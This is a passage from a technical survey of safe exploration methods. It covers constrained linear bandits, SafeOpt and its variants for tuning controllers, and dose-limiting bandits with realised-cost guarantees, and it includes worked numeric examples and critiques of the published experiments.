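If the slack is zero, no finite number of observations is certain to bring the best action into the set. After n exploratory rounds, the edge of the estimated set is still about 1/√n short of the true limit, so each later round loses about 1/√n. The total regret is then roughly

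n + T/√n

which is smallest when n is of order T^(2/3), and the regret is of the same order. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000 for √T. The slower rate also applies if the slack is positive but unknown, because the learner can't tell when to stop exploring.

For that case, Amani and colleagues propose GSLUCB, which estimates a lower bound on the slack during exploration and stops exploring once it has run long enough for that bound. It did better in simulations, but they don't prove a better rate for it. They also leave open whether any algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) when the slack is zero.

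### Optimistic rewards and pessimistic costs

Pacchiano and colleagues avoid the separate exploration phase in a related problem, where each action also produces a noisy cost with its own unknown weights. The learner knows an action x₀, its expected reward r₀, and its expected cost c₀, which is below the limit τ. Their algorithm, LC-LUCB, plays the action with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most τ. Because the cost of x₀ is known, the algorithm estimates the cost weights only in directions orthogonal to x₀.

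As with Safe-LUCB, the best safe action may fail this rule's pessimistic test. Suppose the clinic's current treatment has a side-effect level of 0.1 and the limit is 0.3. The best safe treatment has a level of exactly 0.3, but the data don't rule out 0.7. The clinic can then give it a weight of at most (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.7 − 0.1) = 1/3 in a mixture with the current treatment. An ordinary upper bound on this mixture's reward may be below the best safe treatment's true reward, so the rule may favor a different action, and the usual argument for optimism no longer holds.

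Pacchiano and colleagues solve this by multiplying the reward's confidence margin by a factor a, while leaving the cost's margin unchanged. If the best treatment fails the cost test, the learner must have few data in its direction, so its reward is uncertain too. Let w be the width √(xᵀV⁻¹x) for that treatment. Its pessimistic cost is at most τ + 2βw, so the permitted share p is at least

(τ − c₀)/(τ − c₀ + 2βw)

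Compared with the best treatment, the mixture gives up at most (1 − p)(1 − r₀) in reward, and the wider margin adds at least (a − 1)βpw. This covers the loss if

a ≥ 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)

For the clinic, with r₀ = 0.5, the factor is 6. If the current treatment had a cost of 0.2, it would be 11. The resulting regret bound is of order

(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · d√T

up to logarithms, whether or not the best action lies on the limit. A known action close to the limit therefore makes learning expensive, because it leaves little room for an uncertain candidate. The paper also contains a sentence that claims the problem gets harder as the ratio (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀) gets smaller, but the bound implies the opposite. The result doesn't settle Amani and colleagues' open question, because their learner never observes the cost directly.

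LC-LUCB requires only that the action set contain the line segment from x₀ to every other action, a property called star-convexity that is weaker than convexity. If the set consists of finitely many such segments, choosing an action is computationally easy, because the learner only has to compare x₀ with the furthest safe point on each segment. For a general convex set, choosing an action can be intractable.

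If the learner doesn't know r₀ and c₀, it first plays x₀ repeatedly to estimate them. But it must know x₀ itself, and x₀ must be available in every round with the same expected cost. This is a strong assumption in a contextual problem. If the features describe the patient as well as the treatment, the same drug has a different feature vector for each patient, and a dose that is safe for most people may be unsafe for someone with kidney disease.

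Pacchiano and colleagues also consider a weaker constraint, in which the learner chooses a probability distribution over actions and only the average expected cost must stay below τ. They call their algorithm for this case OPLB, the optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit. This version also works with separate arms, where the learner can find the distribution by linear programming. Under the weaker constraint, the clinic could give the uncertain treatment undiluted to a third of its patients, even if the treatment's expected cost might be 0.7. That may be acceptable for a company that wants to limit the share of users who turn off its notifications, but it protects individual patients less. Even LC-LUCB limits only each patient's expected cost, not the actual reaction.

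### Reducing the computation

The pessimistic test gives the set of permitted actions a curved boundary, because the width √(xᵀV⁻¹x) is not linear in x. Each safety limit adds a second-order cone constraint, which is slower to optimise over than a linear one. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) replaces these with linear constraints by adding random noise to the estimated cost weights as well as to the reward weights.

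Gangrade and Saligrama draw a single random vector, add it to the reward weights and subtract it from every set of cost weights. A draw that makes the best action look more rewarding therefore also makes it look less costly. With at least a constant probability, the best action satisfies all the perturbed limits and appears at least as good as it really is. Independent noise for each weight vector would work poorly, because with several safety limits, the noise in any one of them could exclude the best action. In simple experiments with independent noise, the share of useful draws fell as the number of limits increased.

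The selected action may still be unsafe. When the learner knows a safe action, the S-COLTS version mixes the two, giving the selected action the largest weight that passes the ordinary pessimistic test. Finding this weight is a search over one number, so the curved boundary no longer complicates the main optimisation. If the learner doesn't know how far the safe action is from the limits, it first plays that action repeatedly to estimate the distance.

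In the table below, q is 1 plus the ratio of the safe action's reward gap to its distance from the nearest safety limit. The bounds omit logarithmic factors. "NP-hard" means that no efficient method is known for the general problem.

| Method | Known safe action? | Regret | Total violation | Main computation in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimism with pessimistic costs | Yes | q · d√T | 0 | NP-hard |
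| Its relaxed version | Yes | q · d^(3/2) · √T | 0 | About 2d problems with cone constraints |
| Safe-LTS, an earlier Thompson-sampling method | Yes | q · d^(3/2) · √T | 0 | One problem with cone constraints |
| S-COLTS | Yes | q · d^(3/2) · √T | 0 | One problem with linear constraints |
| DOSS, an optimistic method | No | d√T | d√T | NP-hard |
| R-COLTS | No | d^(3/2) · √T | d^(3/2) · √T | About log T problems with linear constraints |

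S-COLTS has the same regret bound as the other practical methods but is faster. The speedup is greater for learners without a known safe action. A standard relaxation of DOSS would solve (2d)^(m+1) problems in each round, where d is the number of features and m is the number of safety limits. With ten features and five limits, that is 64 million problems. R-COLTS instead draws a small number of perturbations and keeps the one with the highest apparent reward. Another version, E-COLTS, solves only one problem per round, but it adds some forced exploration and requires that some action satisfy all the limits by a margin.

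Neither version can guarantee zero violations, because the first action isn't known to be safe. Both limit the total violation, in which safe rounds don't offset unsafe ones. The average violation per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but the early rounds can be unsafe, so a clinic that drops the assumption of a known safe treatment can't guarantee the safety of its first patients. Gangrade and Saligrama also cite a lower bound showing that either regret or total violation must grow at least as fast as √T in this setting.

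### Sharing data between problems

A per-round floor allows only small steps at first, so data from similar problems are especially valuable. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), several learners, each with its own linear bandit, cooperate to maximise the reward of the whole network, and each must meet the floor relative to its baseline in every round. *Distributed Multi-Task Learning for Stochastic Bandits with Context Distribution and Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) applies the same kind of floor to distributed learning across tasks, and a learner plays its baseline action if its proposed action fails the constraint.

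*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* combines the floor with representation learning, which estimates a small set of directions shared by the weight vectors of many tasks. If 50 hospitals each learned 100 weights separately, they would have to estimate 5,000 numbers. If three shared directions were enough to describe all 50 weight vectors, they would have to estimate 450 numbers, 300 for the directions and 150 for the hospitals' positions along them. As in SCLTS, each learner knows its baseline action and that action's expected reward in every round.

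Sharing also creates a risk, because the hospitals have to estimate the common directions from data, and an error in them affects every hospital's safety test. The confidence intervals therefore have to allow for that error as well as the noise in each hospital's own results. If patients at one hospital respond in a way that the three directions can't describe, its treatments can fall below the floor no matter how much data the other 49 contribute.

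## Tuning continuous parameters safely: SafeOpt

Methods for linear bandits can move outward from a baseline action because a linear reward changes at the same rate everywhere. Many physical systems don't respond linearly. Raising the gain of a drone's position controller makes the drone correct errors more strongly and reach its target faster, but too high a gain makes it overshoot and crash. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt for functions of unknown shape, which assumes that similar settings give similar results.

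In each round, the learner picks a setting xₜ from a finite set and observes f(xₜ) plus noise. Every setting it picks must satisfy f(xₜ) ≥ h, where h is a fixed threshold. The learner starts from a seed set of settings known to be safe, such as the baseline. Setting h to (1 − α)μ₀ gives the same per-round floor as before. The goal is different, however, because SafeOpt looks for a good setting to use after the search and has no bound on the regret during it.

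### Predictions from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the function's values at any finite number of points as jointly normal, and a kernel k(x, x′) specifies the covariance between the values at x and x′. Before any tests, the mean is usually 0 everywhere. After t tests, the predicted mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x) at any point are

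m(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ(Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹yₜ

s(x)² = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ(Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹kₜ(x)

where yₜ contains the results, kₜ(x) the covariances between x and the tested points, Kₜ the covariances among the tested points, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

For example, take the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/0.08) and σ = 0.1. After a single test at x = 0.5 with a result of 0.8, the predictions are:

| Setting | Mean | Standard deviation |
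|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

The test is informative about 0.6 but says almost nothing about 0.9, where the prediction is close to what it was before the test.

SafeOpt uses m(x) ± β · s(x) as its confidence interval. For the intervals to hold at every setting and in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, Sui and colleagues set

β² = 2B² + 300γₜ · [log(t/δ)]³

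Here B is an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures its size and roughness relative to the kernel, and γₜ is the most information that t tests could provide about the function. Even with B = 1, γₜ = 1 and δ = 0.05, β is about 211 in round 10, so a standard deviation of 0.10 would give a margin of 21. Users of SafeOpt therefore replace the formula with a much smaller number, which affects safety.

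### One iteration of SafeOpt

The second assumption is a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the function can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

Suppose the threshold is 0.4, the lower bound at a tested setting is 0.7, and L is 2. The function can't fall from 0.7 to 0.4 over a distance shorter than (0.7 − 0.4)/2 = 0.15, so all settings within 0.15 of the tested one are safe.

In each round, SafeOpt does the following:

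1. It computes a new confidence interval for every setting and keeps only the part that overlaps with the earlier intervals. The intervals therefore never get wider.
2. It enlarges the safe set. A setting x′ is safe if some setting x that was already in the set has a lower bound of at least h + L · |x − x′|.
3. It lists the possible maximisers, the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set.
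4. It lists the possible expanders, the safe settings that would make at least one new setting safe if their true value were equal to their upper bound.
5. It tests the setting with the widest interval from the two lists.

In the example, suppose the tested setting is 0.5 and the available settings are 0.1 apart. The safe set then consists of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6:

| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | Possible maximiser? | Possible expander? | Width |
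|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.65 | No | Yes | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.78 | Yes | No | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | 0.40 |

SafeOpt tests 0.6. If the result raises the lower bound there to 0.65, the safe distance around 0.6 is 0.125, and 0.7 joins the safe set in the next round.

Setting 0.4 can't be the best one, but it is still worth testing because the result may show that 0.3 is safe. A learner that always played the safe setting with the highest upper bound would never test it. Sui and colleagues tested such a rule, SAFE-UCB, and found that it sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it never examined poor settings at the edge of the safe set.

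### The best reachable setting

With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that SafeOpt tests is safe. After enough rounds, the setting with the highest lower bound is also within ε of the best reachable setting, for any accuracy ε > 0 the user picks.

To define "reachable", imagine a learner that knows f at every safe setting up to an error of ε. It can add a setting x′ to the safe set if some safe setting x satisfies

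f(x) − ε − L · |x − x′| ≥ h

The reachable set is the set of settings the learner gets by repeating this step until no new setting passes. SafeOpt's comparator is the highest value of f in that set, which may be lower than the highest value overall.

A function with two peaks illustrates the difference. For settings between 0 and 1, let f(x) be the larger of 0.8 − 2|x − 0.2| and 1 − 2|x − 0.8|. Its peaks are 0.8 at x = 0.2 and 1.0 at x = 0.8. With h = 0.4 and L = 2, a learner that starts at 0.2 can establish that all settings up to 0.4 are safe. It can go no further because f(0.4) equals h, which leaves no margin for another step. The function falls below h between 0.4 and 0.5, reaching a low of 0.3, and is safe again from 0.5 onwards. SafeOpt will settle near the first peak and never test the second, although the unsafe gap is only 0.1 wide.

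A better algorithm couldn't solve this problem with the same information. The results up to 0.4 are equally consistent with a function that stays below the threshold beyond 0.4, so any test there would risk falling below it. The learner needs outside knowledge, such as a safe setting near the second peak to add to the seed set. Newer methods have the same limit. For instance, the method in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) also searches only for the best point reachable from the initial safe region.

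The spacing between available settings also affects how far the search can go. If they are 0.1 apart and L is 2, a setting's lower bound must be at least 0.6 to show that its neighbour is safe. A stretch of settings with a value of 0.55 would then stop the search, even though all of them are well above the threshold.

The theorem also gives a sufficient number of rounds, the smallest t for which

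t/(β²γₜ) ≥ C · (N + 1)/ε², with C = 8/log(1 + 1/σ²)

where N is the number of settings that a learner without measurement error could reach. With seven such settings, σ = 0.1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and B = 1, this comes to about seven billion rounds even if γₜ stayed at 1. The result shows that SafeOpt eventually finds the best reachable setting, but it is no guide to how long a real search takes.

### The original experiments

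Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on functions that matched its assumptions. They drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process on a grid of 50 × 50 points and started from 100 random safe points on each. After 100 rounds, SafeOpt had found better settings on average than SAFE-UCB, and both were very unlikely to test a point below the threshold. GP-UCB, which has no safety test, found higher values than either but tested some unsafe points.

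The second experiment used 943 people's ratings of 1,682 films. The learner recommended films to one person at a time, and the threshold was the average of all ratings. For one person who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, SafeOpt's first four recommendations scored above the threshold, while GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below it.

The third used data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, covering 126 electrode configurations. The aim was to find the configuration that triggered the most muscle activity while avoiding weak responses. In both applications, GP-UCB broke the constraint much earlier than the two safe methods over 300 rounds.

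In these tests, SafeOpt started with good information about the function. For the random functions, Sui and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant from other functions drawn from the same Gaussian process, and for the rats they fitted the kernel to the experimental data. The results show that SafeOpt works when its assumptions are about right, but a user with a new drone or a new patient can't check those assumptions in advance.

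### Tuning a quadrotor

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used SafeOpt on a real drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, to tune two gains of the controller for its position in one direction. One gain sets how strongly the drone reacts to its distance from the target, and the other sets how strongly it reacts to its speed. In each experiment the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and its performance score fell as its errors and control effort increased.

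Some of the 10,000 combinations of gains were certain to cause a crash. The initial controller was stable but poor. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that the threshold can't equal the initial controller's performance, because the learner could then never establish that a neighbouring setting is safe. Under the Lipschitz rule, a baseline with a known value of μ₀ allows a first step of at most αμ₀/L. This limit is 0.025 when μ₀ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and L = 2, and it is zero when α = 0.

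Their version doesn't use a Lipschitz constant, which they considered one more parameter to tune. Instead, a setting counts as safe if its own lower bound from the Gaussian process is above the threshold. To find expanders, the algorithm adds a hypothetical observation of a setting at its upper bound and checks whether any new settings would become safe. Sui and colleagues had already suggested using the lower bounds in this way.

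The drone completed 30 experiments, and its performance never fell below the safety threshold. The first few tests stayed close to the initial gains, later ones spread out to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones concentrated around the best values. The final controller moved the drone quickly and smoothly. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation uses the same kind of model but has no safety test. It would have started with both gains at 0.1, where the model was most uncertain, and those gains make the drone unstable.

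This is good evidence that the method can be practical, since tuning the controller took only 30 experiments of five seconds each. It is weaker evidence for the guarantee, because Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 instead of calculating it and chose the kernel's parameters by judgement. For example, they assumed that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 leads to very different performance. They recommend cautious values for these parameters, although such values require more experiments.

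### What happens when the constants are wrong

Published versions of SafeOpt set β to 2, 3 or 4 instead of calculating it. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue that such choices remove the safety guarantee from every implementation they know of. Newer formulas for calculating β are much tighter than the one from 2015, but they still require the limit B on the function's norm.

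Engineers have no obvious way to find B. With a kernel for which k(x, x) = 1, a function made of a single kernel-shaped bump of height 2 has a norm of 2, and one made of two such bumps far apart has a norm of about 2.8. The norm also depends on how sharp the bumps are, so knowing the highest possible performance isn't enough to set B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that B cannot yet be derived from typical engineering knowledge.

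To see how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each method 10,000 times on each function, with 20 tests per run. The last column below shows how far the function's value at the final setting had risen from the threshold towards its maximum.

| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
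|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The calculated versions used δ = 0.01, so a violation rate of 13.38% is far above the 1% the user allowed. With the correct norm, SafeOpt was safe, but almost a third of the runs never left the starting point. Doubling B as a precaution more than doubles that share.

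### Safety from a slope limit and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues' own method in the table, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), doesn't use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. It assumes that the noise in a measurement never exceeds a known limit E. After a result y at setting x, it adds every setting x′ for which

y − E − L · |x − x′| ≥ h

With a measurement of 0.75, E = 0.05, L = 2 and h = 0.4, the safe distance is again 0.15. The true value at x is at least y − E and can't fall by more than L times the distance from x, so the constraint holds with certainty if L and E are valid. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe setting to test next, so a poor kernel or a small β can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

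LoSBO is not guaranteed to find the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they saw none in their experiments. Retesting a setting lets SafeOpt average out noise, but it gives LoSBO a larger safe distance only if the new result is higher than the earlier ones. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so no value of E is certain to be valid for it.

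The experiment leaves open the main practical question of how to choose L. Fiedler and colleagues calculated it from the true functions and added 10%, which a user can't do. Estimating L from tests doesn't help, since those tests would already have to be safe. A slope limit is at least easier to interpret than a norm, and an engineer may know how sensitive a machine is to a setting. But *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes finding an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant as "not trivial" in practice.

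Controllers are a hard case because their performance can change abruptly at the boundary of stability. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its error by a constant at every step. With a constant of 0.9999 the error slowly disappears, and with 1.0001 it grows without limit. An L large enough to cover this boundary would limit the learner to tiny steps everywhere.

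Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm from the data and update the estimate after each test. They generate 1,000 random functions that fit the results so far, calculate their norms, and use a value near the top of the range. In a check on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low in two cases (1%), below the tolerated rate of 10%. They also tuned two parameters of the balancing controller for a real pendulum, and all 30 iterations were safe.

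This removes the need to guess B, but it assumes instead that the norm of the unknown function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is prior knowledge about the function. If the real system has a sharper drop than the random functions tend to have, the estimated norm can be too low, and tests made before reaching the drop may not reveal it.

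## Continuous doses: a limit on the cost that actually occurs

SafeOpt keeps the expected result of every tested setting above a threshold, but noise can still push a single result below it. This matters little for a drone's performance score, but it matters for a patient, who has one reaction rather than an average of many. Dragazis and Pacchiano therefore limit the realised cost, which is the cost that occurs after each dose.

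The guarantee limits a separate cost and sets no minimum on reward. The known safe action is a dose of zero, which gives the patient no benefit. A clinic that switches from an effective treatment to this method may therefore help its patients less than before, even if the guarantee holds.

### A dose that scales the noise

In each round, a patient arrives with a feature vector x, such as a set of test results. The learner chooses a dose a between 0 and 1 and then observes

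reward = g(a) · (r(x) + ξ_r)

cost = g(a) · (c(x) + ξ_c)

where r(x) and c(x) are the patient's expected benefit and side effects at the full dose, and ξ_r and ξ_c are noise. The response curve g converts a dose into a strength of effect. The learner knows this curve, which rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. In the main version of the problem, r and c are linear in x, each with its own unknown weights.

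The curve multiplies the noise as well as the averages, so a higher dose has less predictable effects. Bandits with a varying noise level are called heteroscedastic, and *Breaking the Total Variance Barrier* (2026) credits Kirschner and Krause (2018) with first formulating them. Dragazis and Pacchiano also give the example of a robot whose next position becomes harder to predict as it moves faster.

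### From an expected cost to a safe dose

Suppose that g(a) = a, the limit τ is 1, a patient's expected cost at the full dose is 1.2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. A limit on expected cost, like the one Pacchiano and colleagues use, allows a dose of up to 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83. At that maximum dose, the expected cost is exactly 1, so any positive noise pushes the actual cost over the limit. If the noise is symmetric, this happens about half the time.

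More data make this worse. Early on, the learner uses a deliberately high estimate of the expected cost, so it chooses a lower dose that leaves some margin for noise. As the estimate becomes more accurate, the dose rises towards 0.83 and that margin disappears.

A limit on the realised cost needs a permanent allowance for noise. Let η be the tolerated probability of breaking the limit in a round. The cost exceeds τ when

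ξ_c > τ/g(a) − c(x)

Dragazis and Pacchiano assume that the noise is sub-Gaussian with a known parameter σ, which means that the probability of noise of at least u is no more than exp(−u²/(2σ²)) for any positive u. This bound equals η when u = σ√(2 log(1/η)). The dose is therefore safe if the right side of the inequality above is at least that large, or

g(a) ≤ τ / (c(x) + σ√(2 log(1/η)))

If the denominator is zero or negative, even the full dose is safe. In the example, with σ = 0.3 and η = 0.05, the allowance for noise is 0.73 and the highest dose is 1/(1.2 + 0.73), or about 0.52.

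| Rule | Highest dose | Chance of breaking the limit if the noise is normal |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected cost | 0.83 | 50% |
| Limit on realised cost, normal distribution known | 0.59 | 5% |
| Limit on realised cost, tail bound only | 0.52 | 0.7% |

The tail bound must hold for every sub-Gaussian distribution with the same parameter, so it is stricter than necessary for any particular one. A clinic that knew the noise was normally distributed could give a dose of 0.59 and still meet its 5% tolerance.

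The new rule doesn't require a new kind of learner. If 0.73 · g(a) were added to every observed cost, the expected cost at the full dose would rise to 1.93, and a method that limits expected cost would also stop at 0.52. Dragazis and Pacchiano change which quantity is limited, and they describe the difference as mainly conceptual.

### High-Probability Constrained UCB

The learner doesn't know c(x), so their algorithm, High-Probability Constrained UCB, replaces it with a pessimistic estimate. For the first patient, it uses the largest value that c(x) could have, BD, where B and D again limit the lengths of the weight and feature vectors. If BD is 2, the first dose in the example is 1/(2 + 0.73) = 0.37. In each later round, the algorithm does the following:

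1. It divides every past reward and cost by g(a) for the dose given in that round. The results are r(x) + ξ_r and c(x) + ξ_c, whose noise no longer depends on the dose. It leaves out rounds with a dose of zero, which contain no information.
2. It fits one regularised least-squares regression to the rescaled rewards and another to the rescaled costs.
3. It computes the upper confidence bound of each prediction for the new patient, using the same type of ellipsoid as CLUCB. The upper bound is optimistic for the reward and pessimistic for the cost.
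4. It inserts the pessimistic cost into the safe-dose formula.
5. If the optimistic reward is at least zero, it gives the highest dose that the formula allows. Otherwise, it gives none.

If the estimated cost is 1.2 with a margin of 0.4, the patient gets a dose of 0.43. When more data reduce the margin to 0.1, a similar patient gets 0.49. Both bounds have exact formulas, so the algorithm doesn't have to search over doses or weights.

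Step 1 implies that a tiny dose is as informative as a full one, because the noise shrinks along with the effect. Using small doses for safety therefore doesn't slow learning. In the earlier clinic example, diluting the new drug did slow learning, because the effect shrank while the noise stayed the same.

Real measurements are unlikely to behave this way. Suppose the instrument that measures side effects has an error of 0.1 at every dose. At a dose of 0.1, step 1 turns this into an error of 1, more than three times the assumed σ. The confidence intervals would then be too narrow at the low doses a cautious learner starts with.

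### Regret relative to an equally cautious clinic

With high probability, the regret in the linear version is at most of order

(1 + BD/τ) · d√T

up to logarithmic factors, for any sequence of patients. One part of the proof covers patients whom the learner treats although the drug doesn't benefit them, because its reward estimate is too optimistic. The other covers doses that are too low because the cost estimate is too pessimistic. If the pessimistic estimate is too high by e, the strength of the effect, g(a), falls short by at most e/τ.

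That limit can be very loose. In the example, a margin of 0.4 lowers the dose from 0.52 to 0.43, a loss of 0.09, while the limit is 0.4. If τ were 0.1 instead of 1, the actual loss would be about 0.009 and the limit would be 4, although a dose can't exceed 1.

The tolerated probability η doesn't appear in the bound because regret is measured against a clinic that knows all the weights but follows the same safe-dose formula. Regret therefore doesn't include the benefit lost by following the formula. In the example, lowering the dose from 0.83 to 0.52 reduces the expected benefit by 38% for every patient, but a learner that always gave 0.52 would have zero regret.

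Dragazis and Pacchiano call the bound tight because d√T is the best possible rate for linear bandits in general. But they don't prove a lower bound for this problem, and the general result concerns learners whose actions determine what they find out. Here every positive dose is equally informative, so a faster rate may be possible.

They also extend the method to nonlinear rewards and costs. The learner then considers all functions in a known class whose predictions for past patients are close to those of the best fit, and uses the highest predicted reward and the highest predicted cost among them. The regret is of order

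√(d_r · T · ρ_r) + (1/τ) · √(d_c · T · ρ_c)

where ρ_r and ρ_c measure how far a plausible function may differ from the best fit. The numbers d_r and d_c are the eluder dimensions of the two classes. An eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of patients in which each one can still come as a surprise, because two functions in the class nearly agree on all earlier patients but disagree on this one. If the class is so flexible that one patient's result implies nothing about another's, the eluder dimension is as large as the number of distinct patients, and the bound is useless.

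### Experiments on simulated patients and batteries

The first experiments used simulated contexts with five or ten features. Dragazis and Pacchiano drew the contexts and both weight vectors at random, scaled them to length 1, and ran 10,000 rounds with each of five random seeds. They compared the share of rounds that broke the limit with that of a method that limits only the expected cost:

| Limit τ | High-Probability Constrained UCB | Limit on expected cost |
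|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 23.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 20.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.02% | 13.2% |

The first rate is constant because of the safe-dose formula. Whenever the formula keeps the dose below 1, only noise larger than the allowance can push the cost over the limit, and the allowance doesn't depend on τ. The other method improves as τ rises because more patients can take the full dose and stay well below the limit.

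The difference is large, but it is weak evidence about how well the learner estimates costs. The expected-cost method is designed to limit only the expected cost, so the actual cost would often have exceeded the limit even with perfect knowledge. The paper also doesn't report the noise level or the value of η for these runs, so readers can't compare the 0.02% with the rate the user was willing to accept. If it was far below η, the doses were lower than they had to be.

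The simulated patients are unusual too. Their features are symmetric around zero, so the drug lowers the cost on average for about half of them and does more harm than good for the other half. A well-informed learner gives the second group no dose, and giving no dose can't break the limit. If the published rates count all rounds, the rates among treated patients would be about twice as high.

Dragazis and Pacchiano report reward only as regret curves. They compared their algorithm at τ = 0.5 with a variant that saves computation by giving the cautious first-round dose half the time, and found similar regret. But a learner that keeps giving half its patients that dose loses a fixed amount per round on average, so its regret must eventually grow in proportion to T. The similar curves suggest that 10,000 rounds were too few to separate the two. They don't compare their algorithm's reward with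 that of the expected-cost method, so the experiments don't show how much reward it gives up for its lower violation rate.

The second set of experiments used NASA data on ageing lithium-ion batteries. The current was the dose, the change in voltage was the reward, and the temperature was the cost. To produce the context, Dragazis and Pacchiano gave the records of the previous five time steps to Gemma, a language model, which converted them into 2,048 numbers. They fitted a linear model to about 100,000 samples, treated its weights as the true weights, and tested the algorithm on the remaining data with cost limits of 0.1 and 0.2.

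They report regret for these tests but no violation rates. The tests were also built so that the linear assumption held, as in the test by Garcelon and colleagues with joke ratings. The algorithm handled thousands of features, with a total running time of about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, but the results don't show that it would keep a real battery below a temperature limit. Dragazis and Pacchiano leave clinical tests to future work.

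### When the response curve or the noise bound is wrong

Patients may differ in how strongly they react, but the model gives them all the same response curve. Dragazis and Pacchiano suggest estimating this curve from earlier studies, and they note that reward and cost could have separate curves. Suppose the learner assumes g(a) = a but the true curve is √a. If the learner has the correct expected cost of 1.2, it gives a dose of 0.52, which has the effect it expects from a dose of 0.72. With normal noise, the cost would then exceed the limit 26% of the time instead of at most 5%. The learner would lower the dose after observing higher costs than expected, but some patients would already have received too much.

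The noise bound matters as much. If the true standard deviation is 0.6 instead of 0.3, a dose of 0.52 breaks the limit 11% of the time. The model also uses the same σ for every patient, although some patients' reactions may be harder to predict than others'.

Dragazis and Pacchiano point out that σ can come from data or from known limits on the observations, but using known limits can make the allowed dose much smaller than necessary. For example, if the cost at the full dose always lies between 0 and 3, the standard value of σ is 1.5 and the formula allows a dose of 0.21. A dose of 0.33 would still never break the limit, because even the worst reaction would cost 1.

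Some noise has no valid σ. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) tests noise that grows with the action and produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution. It warns that the usual sub-Gaussian bounds may lead to safety violations in this case, and instead derives its bounds from simulated samples of the noise.

### More than one dose

With one drug, the safe doses form an interval that starts at zero, and the learner only has to find its upper end. With two drugs, many combinations lie on the edge of the safe region, and the learner must also work out which is best.

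*Risk-Aware Continuous Control with Neural Contextual Bandits* (Ayala-Romero, Garcia-Saavedra and Costa-Perez, 2023) allows several continuous actions and doesn't need a noise bound. It trains a neural network to predict quantiles of each cost, such as the value that the cost stays below with 99.5% probability. For this quantile, training penalizes a prediction that is too low 199 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. A second network chooses the actions and receives a penalty when the predicted quantile exceeds the limit.

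In a test on a 5G mobile network, this method was the only one that consistently met the reliability target, and it used 8.5% more power. But the learner explores by adding random noise to its actions, and its quantile estimates are unreliable until it has enough data, so the method offers no protection comparable to that of the cautious first dose.

A clinic might also want to limit another property of the outcome, such as its variance. *Constrained Contextual Online Decision Making* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) allows this by estimating the whole distribution of outcomes. The method requires a finite set of actions and starts by trying each one once, whatever the context, so these first trials may break the limit.

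### A tolerance for each round

The guarantee of High-Probability Constrained UCB applies to each round separately. With η = 0.05 and 10,000 patients, an average of 500 patients may exceed the limit on side effects. If each patient had exactly a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, independent of the others, the chance that none of the first 100 exceeded it would be 0.6%. The confidence intervals can also fail, with a separate probability δ over the whole run.

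A clinic that wants at most a 5% chance of any violation among 10,000 patients, apart from δ, can divide the tolerance by 10,000. In the example, this lowers the highest dose from 0.52 to 0.37. The reduction is moderate because the allowance grows only with the square root of log(1/η). But the calculation now depends on reactions that occur in at most one in 200,000 patients, and a clinic has little data to check the sub-Gaussian assumption for such rare reactions.

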